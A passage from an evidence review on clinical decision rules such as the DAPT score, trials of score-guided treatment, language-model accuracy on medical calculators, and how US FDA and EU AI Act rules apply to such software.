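| Serious bleeding | +0.20 (−1.20 to 1.60) | +2.58 (0.71 to 4.46) | 0.046 |

This is some of the best evidence for the score, because the developers had already fixed the points and the cutoff, the patients were new, and both contrasts went in the predicted direction. The estimated increase in bleeding from longer treatment at low scores was also larger than in the DAPT Study, though less precise.

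But longer treatment was effective in high scorers only if they had a paclitaxel-coated stent, a type doctors rarely use now. In these patients, it prevented 7.55 events per 100. In the DAPT Study, 4,703 patients had everolimus-coated stents, which were still widely used when the developers published the score. Among them, continuing treatment prevented 1.9 ischaemic events per 100 at high scores and 0.5 at low scores, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). The score might therefore partly reflect how older stents behaved.

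Other trials gave less support. According to Chichareon and colleagues, the score did not separate patients by ischaemic events or bleeding in ISAR-SAFE, which compared 6 months of both drugs with 12. In GLOBAL LEADERS, patients took either ticagrelor (a stronger relative of clopidogrel) or aspirin alone in the second year. If high scorers gain more from stronger treatment, ticagrelor should have helped them more than low scorers. It prevented 0.25 ischaemic events per 100 high scorers and 0.51 per 100 low scorers, a difference well within chance (p = 0.54). This result is weak evidence against the score, because only 116 patients had an ischaemic event and the trial compared two single drugs, not one drug with two.

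### A trial of the score itself

PARTHENOPE was the first trial to randomly assign patients to treatment guided by the DAPT score or to standard treatment. Piccolo, Calabrò and colleagues, in *Rationale and design of the PARTHENOPE trial*, describe the plan. Between January 2020 and June 2022, 14 Italian hospitals enrolled 2,107 patients who were having a stent fitted. Patients in the standard group were to take both drugs for 12 months. In the personalised group, doctors used this rule:

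| Order | Condition | Duration of both drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score of 2 or more | 24 months |
| 2 | Acute illness, such as a heart attack | 6 months |
| Default | Everyone else | 3 months |

The main outcome combined death, heart attack, stroke, an urgent repeat procedure on the same artery, and bleeding that needed medical attention. Within 24 months, 18.6% of the personalised group and 22.2% of the standard group had at least one of these events, a difference of 3.54 percentage points (p = 0.040).

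*Personalized or Standard Duration of Dual Antiplatelet Therapy After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (Piccolo, Calabrò and colleagues, 2025) gives the confidence interval as −6.99 to −0.99, but "−0.99" is probably a misprint for "−0.09". An interval for a difference like this should be nearly symmetrical around the estimate, and the published one is not. The trial's counts and p value also both imply an upper end of about −0.1. With that correction, the interval would only just exclude zero.

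Most of the difference came from heart attacks, which fell by 2.29 points, and urgent repeat procedures, which fell by 1.30. Bleeding was similar in the two groups (difference −0.41 points, interval −2.92 to 2.10). The investigators had planned the trial to detect a 30% relative reduction in events and observed about half that.

PCRonline's *Antithrombotic therapies* describes the trial as open-label, meaning patients and doctors knew the assigned treatment. Knowing this could affect decisions such as whether to repeat a procedure urgently, although a committee that did not know the assignments judged every event.

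### How much credit the score deserves

The DAPT score was built for deciding whether to stop or continue treatment at one year, and the DAPT Study randomised patients who had already completed that year without an event. In PARTHENOPE, doctors calculated the score before the patient left hospital, when nobody knew who would bleed in the first year. The treatment rule also went beyond the score, since low scorers received 3 or 6 months depending on whether their illness was acute. The result therefore supports a three-way rule used at the time of stenting, but does not directly test the decision at one year.

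It is also unclear how much the score contributed to the result. Cardiovascular News' *Timing DAPT based on risk score may reduce risk of adverse events* reports that 60.3% of the personalised group were assigned 24 months of DAPT. Most of the benefit appeared between months 12 and 24, when these patients were due to take two drugs and the standard group only aspirin. The DAPT Study had already shown that continuing both drugs past a year prevents heart attacks on average.

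A useless score could have produced the same result. Suppose that taking both drugs for 24 months instead of 12 prevented 6 events per 100 in every kind of patient, and that stopping before 12 months made no difference. Giving 24 months of treatment to a random 60% of patients would then prevent 3.6 events per 100, about the reduction seen in PARTHENOPE, and giving it to everyone would prevent 6.

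The bleeding results don't rule this out. Longer treatment usually causes more bleeding, but the personalised group also included patients who stopped early, and the interval includes an increase of up to 2 bleeds per 100.

The trial assigned these durations:

| Score | 3 or 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | Nobody | Standard group | Personalised group |
| Below 2 | Personalised group | Standard group | Nobody |

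The investigators recorded scores in both groups, so they can compare 24 months with 12 among high scorers and a short course with 12 months among low scorers. They cannot show that the score identifies who needs longer treatment, because the trial assigned no low scorers to 24 months. A trial that randomly assigned patients to 12 or 24 months, whatever their score, would provide the missing comparison.

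*DAPT Duration Post-PCI*, from Radcliffe Cardiology, describes a Korean trial, HOST-BR, that came closer to this design. It divided patients into two groups by bleeding risk and randomised treatment duration within each. But it compared 1 month with 3 months in the high-risk group and 3 months with 12 months in the other, so it also does not show how the same change in duration affects both groups.

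Piccolo argues in Cardiovascular News that the true test of a score is whether patients randomised to score-guided care do better. Hospitals that now give everyone 12 months of DAPT can reasonably take that view, because PARTHENOPE compared the two strategies they would choose between. Yet the subtitle of a commentary by Yeh, Secemsky and Cohen (2025), "The Ultimate Validation?", is still a fair question. The trial is good evidence for the strategy as a whole, though its p value is borderline. PRODIGY is smaller and older but more informative about the score's ability to tell patients apart. *The evolution of dual antiplatelet therapy in patients with coronary artery disease* notes that European guidelines mention the score only in a supplement and give no graded recommendation for using bleeding risk scores.

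### An oxygen model trained in one trial and tested in another

Intensive care doctors have to choose a target blood oxygen level for patients on ventilators. Trials have found little average difference between lower and higher targets. Buell and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on PILOT, an American trial with 1,682 patients, to predict how the choice of target would affect each patient's chance of dying within 28 days. They applied the model to 965 patients in ICU-ROX, a trial in Australia and New Zealand.

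Because ICU-ROX had also assigned targets at random, the researchers could compare outcomes on the two targets among patients for whom the model favoured each one. Patients tended to do better on the target the model favoured (p = 0.02). Giving each patient the favoured target instead of a randomly assigned one would have led to an estimated 6.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9). Random assignment is generally easy to beat, but the two targets gave similar results on average here, so giving everyone whichever target was better on average would not have been much harder to beat.

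This test is stronger than testing on a held-out sample, because the hospitals, countries and years all differed. It is also much cheaper than running a new trial like PARTHENOPE, but it requires data from a second trial that compared the same treatments and recorded the same characteristics.

The result is an estimate from fewer than 1,000 patients, and nobody used the model to choose their treatment. Villar, Szakmany and colleagues (2025), in *ARDS Subphenotypes as a Guide to Therapy and Enrollment into Therapeutic Trials*, suggest that varied effects like these could explain why many intensive care trials find no average benefit. They also call predicting individual effects "extremely challenging" in patients whose condition changes quickly. The model is a black box, so a hospital that wanted a readable version would have to fit a surrogate rule and test that rule too.

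### PETRUSHKA: testing a tool, a conversation and a choice together

PETRUSHKA is a web tool that helps patients and doctors choose an antidepressant. According to *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility*, its developers used individual data from 130 randomised trials with over 40,000 participants, and the health records of more than 25 million patients in England. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* explains that the tool combines several prediction models with the patient's preferences, mainly about which side effects to avoid, and produces a ranked list of drugs for the patient and doctor to discuss.

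The trial, published in *JAMA* in 2026, randomly assigned adults with major depression to a drug chosen with the tool or to usual care. It recruited 520 people at 47 sites in three countries (Psychiatric Times, 2026). By eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group and 27% of the usual-care group had stopped taking their antidepressant (ReachMD, *Decision Support Tool Personalizes Antidepressant Treatment in MDD*, 2026). At 24 weeks, depression scores were 1.92 points lower with the tool (95% interval 0.78 to 3.06), and anxiety scores were also lower.

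The University of Oxford (2026), which developed the tool, describes this as the first demonstration that a clinical prediction tool works in mental health, but the investigators warned that the open design and the large amount of missing data limit the validity of the findings. The 24-week comparison of depression scores included 258 people, about half of those recruited.

As in PARTHENOPE, the comparison measures the effect of the whole strategy. People might keep taking a drug because the models identified the one that suited them best, because they avoided a side effect they particularly disliked, or because they had a say in the decision. A third group that discussed side effects without seeing the models' predictions would help separate these explanations. If that group did just as well, a clinic could use a simple chart of side effects instead of the models.

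Earlier research gives some reason to suspect that preferences mattered more than prediction. Simon, a commentator quoted in Psychiatric Times, said that genetic, imaging and other biomarker research had failed to find reproducible predictors of response to specific drugs.

### Patterns that did not hold up

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe form of lung failure with many causes. In 2014 Calfee and colleagues used 27 clinical variables and eight blood markers to sort patients from two trials into "hyper-inflammatory" and "hypo-inflammatory" groups. The method groups patients with similar profiles and does not use differences in how well a treatment works.

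The groups clearly differed in prognosis, but it is much less certain that they need different treatments. In a reanalysis of one trial, hyper-inflammatory patients appeared more likely to survive if they took simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin. A reanalysis of a trial of rosuvastatin, another statin, found no such difference. Villar and colleagues say that the inflammatory groups did not explain differences in treatment effects in several recent trials, and that the original findings may have been false positives. They argue that the groups may mainly reflect how sick patients are, or how their bodies respond to infection.

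A patient's category can also change within a day. Villar and colleagues sorted 300 patients by oxygen levels and ventilator pressure at diagnosis and again after 24 hours of standard care, and many had changed group by then. Hospital death rates across the later groups ranged from 23% to 60%, so the second grouping was useful for prognosis. But a rule that uses only the first measurement would treat some patients based on a group they were no longer in. The PANTHER trial is now testing simvastatin and other drugs in the two inflammatory groups.

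Predicting outcomes is easier than predicting treatment effects, but even outcome models can fail in a new trial. In 2024 Chekroud and colleagues studied models that predicted how patients with schizophrenia would do on antipsychotic drugs. The models did well in the trial they were built from but no better than chance in other trials. Most of Santana and colleagues' heart failure models had a similar problem predicting treatment effects.

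### Deciding whether to believe a subgroup claim

Two sets of criteria, both published in 2020, help readers judge such claims before a second trial is available. The PATH statement (Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity) covers models that combine several characteristics. It favours risk modelling when a treatment works on average, and recommends reporting benefits as absolute differences. It is more cautious about effect modelling, and advises researchers to include a characteristic that changes the relative effect only if several lines of credible evidence support it, not just a small p value.

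The DAPT score is close to what PATH recommends because it is based on risk models with constant relative effects. The 2025 review *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* supports the distinction between risk models and effect models. It found most claims from risk models credible, but only about a third of claims from effect models.

ICEMAN (Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses) is a checklist for claims about a single effect modifier, with five main questions for randomised trials. The answers below treat the DAPT score and the oxygen model's prediction as if each were one characteristic.

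| Question | DAPT score in the DAPT Study | Oxygen model in ICU-ROX |
|---|---|---|
| Did the investigators predict the direction in advance? | Mostly: they planned the score and expected high-risk patients to gain more | Yes, the model came from an earlier trial |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Little from other trials | Yes, from PILOT |
| Does a test of interaction make chance unlikely? | p < 0.001 for ischaemic events, 0.02 for bleeding | p = 0.02 |
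| Did they test only a few modifiers? | One score, but built from 37 candidates | One prediction |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cutoffs? | No, they chose the cutoff after seeing the results | Yes, the dividing line is a predicted effect of zero |

Under ICEMAN, chance is an unlikely explanation only if the p value is 0.005 or less, and a likely one if it is between 0.01 and 0.05. One clearly bad answer usually limits a claim to moderate credibility at best, so the cutoff alone would limit the credibility of the DAPT score's original result.

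The DAPT score does better on most of ICEMAN's questions in PRODIGY, because its points and cutoff were already fixed. But its p values there, 0.030 and 0.046, are weak evidence by ICEMAN's standard, as is the oxygen model's p value of 0.02.

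## Rules inside clinical software and what the law requires

Doctors can calculate the DAPT score by typing a patient's details into a web form, letting the hospital's record system fill them in, or asking a language model to read the notes and work out the score. All three methods automate the arithmetic, but they also create new ways to use the wrong inputs or the wrong version of the rule.

### Web forms and record systems

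MDCalc's *Dual Antiplatelet Therapy (DAPT) Score* is a web form with nine fields, one for each item in the score. It adds up the points and shows advice for totals below 2 and for totals of 2 or more. Someone has to copy the nine details from the patient's record, which *AgentMD* notes interrupts clinicians' work and raises the risk of data-entry errors.

A record system can fill in the fields automatically, but a smoking status may be years old, and an earlier heart attack may appear only in a scanned letter. Units can also change over time. The 1985 tamoxifen rule uses progesterone receptor (PR) levels in femtomoles per milligram of protein, whereas laboratories now usually report the percentage of tumour cells that stain for the receptor. Software that read "PR 5%" as a level of 5 would apply the rule to the wrong measurement without warning.

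The program can also contain mistakes. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the code of 55 clinical calculators against their published sources and found more than 20 errors. In one calculator, a misspelling of "liver disease" removed the points for that condition from every patient who had it. Another multiplied instead of dividing when converting units. These calculators supply the answers for a research test and do not run in hospitals, but they had been public since 2024 and many research groups had relied on them.

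Some calculators also exist in several valid versions. The MELD score for liver disease and a common formula for kidney function have both been revised, so a software update can change a patient's result even when the patient's condition is the same. A doctor's pocket card also goes out of date, but unlike software, it can't be changed without the doctor noticing.

### Asking a language model for the score

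Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read notes that a web form cannot. Their ability to calculate scores is usually tested with MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and works out the result of one of 55 calculators. In October 2026, *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues) used this test to compare a model that answered directly with one that only extracted the inputs and passed them to a coded calculator. Krohn-Grimberghe had earlier tested models with the rule included in the question. Both sets of results are for the corrected version of the test, which has 1,100 questions.

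| Method | Model | Correct answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the rule from memory | GLM-4.6V | 51.9% | Krohn-Grimberghe, March 2026 |
| Gets the rule with the question | GLM-4.6V | 81.5% | Krohn-Grimberghe, March 2026 |
| Answers directly after training on examples | Qwen3-8B | 69.5% | Zhong and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Extracts the inputs for a coded calculator | Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | Zhong and colleagues, October 2026 |

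These are small or mid-range models. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that a stronger one, GPT-5.2-Thinking, would get about 95% to 97% right if it had the rule and could use tools.

Older published scores are too low, partly because of errors in the answer key. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) found that at least 27% of the benchmark's original answers were probably wrong or impossible to work out from the notes. Marking against the original answers understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points.

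A coded calculator removes the model's arithmetic errors, but the model can still misread notes, and the code can add errors. Of the 146 wrong answers that remained in the October study, 80 came from misread notes and 66 from the calculators, which another model, GPT-5.5, had written. One calculator searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and converted a dose to 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of 6.03 mg. This kind of error affects every patient on the drug. When GPT-5.5 wrote the calculators without looking up the rules or testing its code, they gave the right answer for only 74% of patients even with correct inputs, compared with 95% when it did both.

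Models do much worse if nobody tells them which score to use. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedMCP-Calc*, gave 23 models a patient database and vague requests like those a busy doctor might make. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, calculated 33.9% of the scores correctly. Most models rarely ran code, although they could have; GPT-5 did so about once every 17 tasks. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures are better evidence of what makes the task hard than of current error rates.

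### Real hospital records

Hospital records are less tidy than test questions. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 255 heart patients in Berlin. Six language models calculated stroke and bleeding risk for some patients and the risk of heart surgery for others. Cardiologists worked out the correct scores separately. The table shows how closely each method's risk categories matched the correct ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

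| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Model reads and calculates | 0.32 |
| Model reads with the help of published papers, code calculates | 0.39 |
| Model reads with experts' instructions for each item, code calculates | 0.78 |
| Scores the patients' own doctors had recorded | 0.31 |

Moving the arithmetic to code made the errors much smaller, but most of the improvement in agreement came from the experts' instructions. For example, one item in the bleeding score is "hypertension", defined as a systolic blood pressure above 160. Models working alone often gave the point to anyone diagnosed with hypertension, even if drugs controlled it. Roeschl and colleagues suggest that similar misunderstandings by doctors, along with copying old scores to save time, may explain the doctors' low agreement.

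For the stroke score, more than 97% of the language models' totals matched the points they had assigned. For the surgery score, which uses a logistic regression, five of the six models produced totals that matched their own inputs at most 16% of the time. Whole-number points therefore help language models as well as people. If code does the sum, however, there is no need to round the weights, and Roeschl and colleagues argue that automation could make more complex formulas practical. Easy arithmetic would then no longer be a reason to use simple rules, but clinicians' ability to check them still would be.

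### Blank fields

Software also needs a way to handle missing inputs. It can automatically check whether a missing value could change the decision, as a clinician can by hand, instead of assuming the value is normal.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested this approach on 1,200 invented emergency cases. A language model marked each input as present, absent or unknown. Code then calculated the range of possible scores and asked only the questions that could change the risk category. This method got 99.4% of categories right with 0.92 questions per case, whereas asking about every blank took 1.78 questions per case and was no more accurate. Counting blanks as normal placed 8.5% of patients in too low a category. That 8.5% could be lower in practice, because half of the cases were designed so that the notes did not settle the category.

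Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than those in the January study, did the whole task itself and got 99.6% right. When the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or didn't know the answer, the model's accuracy fell to 83.5%, compared with 87.0% for the code, and the model sometimes answered before it had enough information. Real notes leave a lot out; in a sample of 584 published case reports, only 52% contained enough information to determine the risk category.

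### The American test: can a clinician review the basis?

In the United States, software that recommends treatments can be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law exempts some of it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January, and it is not legally binding. Software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

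1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Most rules in this report use ordinary medical information, so they meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet because a treatment policy usually returns a single treatment, and the FDA says that software giving a "specific" treatment directive does not meet it. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the 2026 version as more relaxed on this point, because the FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically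 appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This exception fits a learned policy poorly, because investigators randomise patients between treatments when more than one seems appropriate. A developer could avoid the problem by showing all the treatments in order of preference, which the FDA accepts.

To see how the fourth condition works, suppose a developer turns the chronic depression list into software and adds a first line, because nefazodone can damage the liver:

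1. If the patient has liver disease, psychotherapy.
2. Otherwise, if somatic anxiety is above 1 and retardation is above 2, nefazodone.
3. Otherwise, if Hamilton anxiety is above 23 and sleep disturbance is above 2, psychotherapy.
4. Otherwise, the combination.

| What the FDA recommends providing | Four-line list | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs and how to obtain them | Five inputs, all named in the list; instructions for rating them are extra | The developer can list them, but there may be hundreds |
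| How the logic applied to this patient | The first line that holds | A separate explanation of which inputs mattered most |
| The data and validation results | Not in the list | Not in the model |
| Missing or unexpected inputs | Easy to see if the software stops at the unanswered line | Hidden if the software fills the gaps itself |

The list makes review much easier, but a black-box model does not automatically fail. The FDA includes machine learning among the methods that a developer can describe in plain language. In one of its examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The software fails because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the data or the variables that influenced each recommendation. Another developer could disclose all of these, but it is less certain that a doctor could then really review the recommendation.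 Ghassemi and colleagues argue that explanations of individual black-box decisions are unreliable.

Even a short rule can count as a device if it is used for urgent decisions. The septic shock tree has only three questions, but doctors treating shock have little time to review anything. According to the FDA, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth condition because people under time pressure rely too much on automated suggestions. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review noticed that the 2026 guidance also ruled out urgent decisions under the third condition in one place, perhaps by oversight. The 29 January version deleted that reference, but their warning that urgent software is more likely to count as a device still holds.

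### What reading the rule does not reveal

The four-line depression list omits three facts that matter more to a psychiatrist's decision than its cutoffs do: the list came from one trial, 647 patients had complete data, and giving everyone the combination may work better than following the list.

The FDA's guidance describes similar software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The inputs are clear and the decision is not urgent, but the software still counts as a device because it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. The four-line list would have the same problem if it appeared on screen by itself.

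MDCalc's advice for the DAPT score also doesn't show how strong the evidence is. It states that longer treatment "may cause greater harm than benefit" below 2 points and may do the opposite at 2 or more, without indicating that the DAPT Study's evidence is much weaker at low scores. Two more lines with the number of patients and the confidence intervals would show doctors this.

### The European rules

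The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for recommendations that a clinician can review, so a four-line decision list is not exempt just because it is readable. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about a patient's treatment is normally a medical device in Class IIa or higher, and an independent body has to assess it before it goes on sale.

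The EU's AI Act adds duties if the software is also an AI system. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes all AI systems that are medical devices as high-risk under the Act. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes a narrow exception for some devices that manufacturers can certify themselves. The provider of a high-risk system must give users instructions that explain the system's accuracy and limits and help them interpret its output. The provider must also design the system so that a person can oversee it, watch for over-reliance on it and override it.

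Those duties do not yet apply, because the EU postponed them in 2026. The new dates are in *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). According to Taylor Wessing, the European Parliament had proposed handling AI medical devices mainly under the medical device rules, but the final agreement kept both sets of requirements.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
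| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the postponement does not cover systems that interact directly with people. A chatbot that discusses a DAPT score with a patient must therefore already make clear that it is an AI system, but the developer of a black-box treatment model has until August 2028 to meet the human oversight requirements.

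### Whether a points score counts as AI

The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce an output. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, contain support both for and against counting a learned treatment rule as an AI system.

The guidelines exclude software that follows "fixed human-programmed rules", a description that seems to fit a points score, but only if no learning, reasoning or modelling was involved at any stage, including development. An algorithm learned the depression list from data, even though the finished list never changes. The guidelines also give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI, although doctors supplied the knowledge in them, but elsewhere mention "non-AI medical device expert systems".

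The guidelines are just as unclear about regression. Privacy World's *The ReAIlity of What an AI System Is* (2025) reads them as excluding traditional statistical models. The sentence itself, which Stevens & Bolton quote, excludes systems that "accelerate and approximate" established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". This could exclude regression itself or only software that speeds it up. Some compliance advisers instead say that software can count as AI if it learned from data even once during development. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* criticises the guidelines for not letting organisations assess their own position with legal certainty.

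The table gives the most likely answers on the current wording.

| Form of the rule | AI system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Printed card | No | The definition covers only machine-based systems |
| Calculator for a rule that doctors wrote | Probably not | People defined the whole rule |
| Calculator for the DAPT score | Unclear | Regression models produced the points, which people then rounded and fixed |
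| Software for a list or tree that an algorithm learned | Probably | The algorithm derived the rule from data |
| Language model that fills in any of these | Yes | The model infers the inputs from the notes |

A hospital software company that adds a language model to its DAPT calculator would therefore bring the product under the AI Act, even if the nine items and the cutoff stayed the same.
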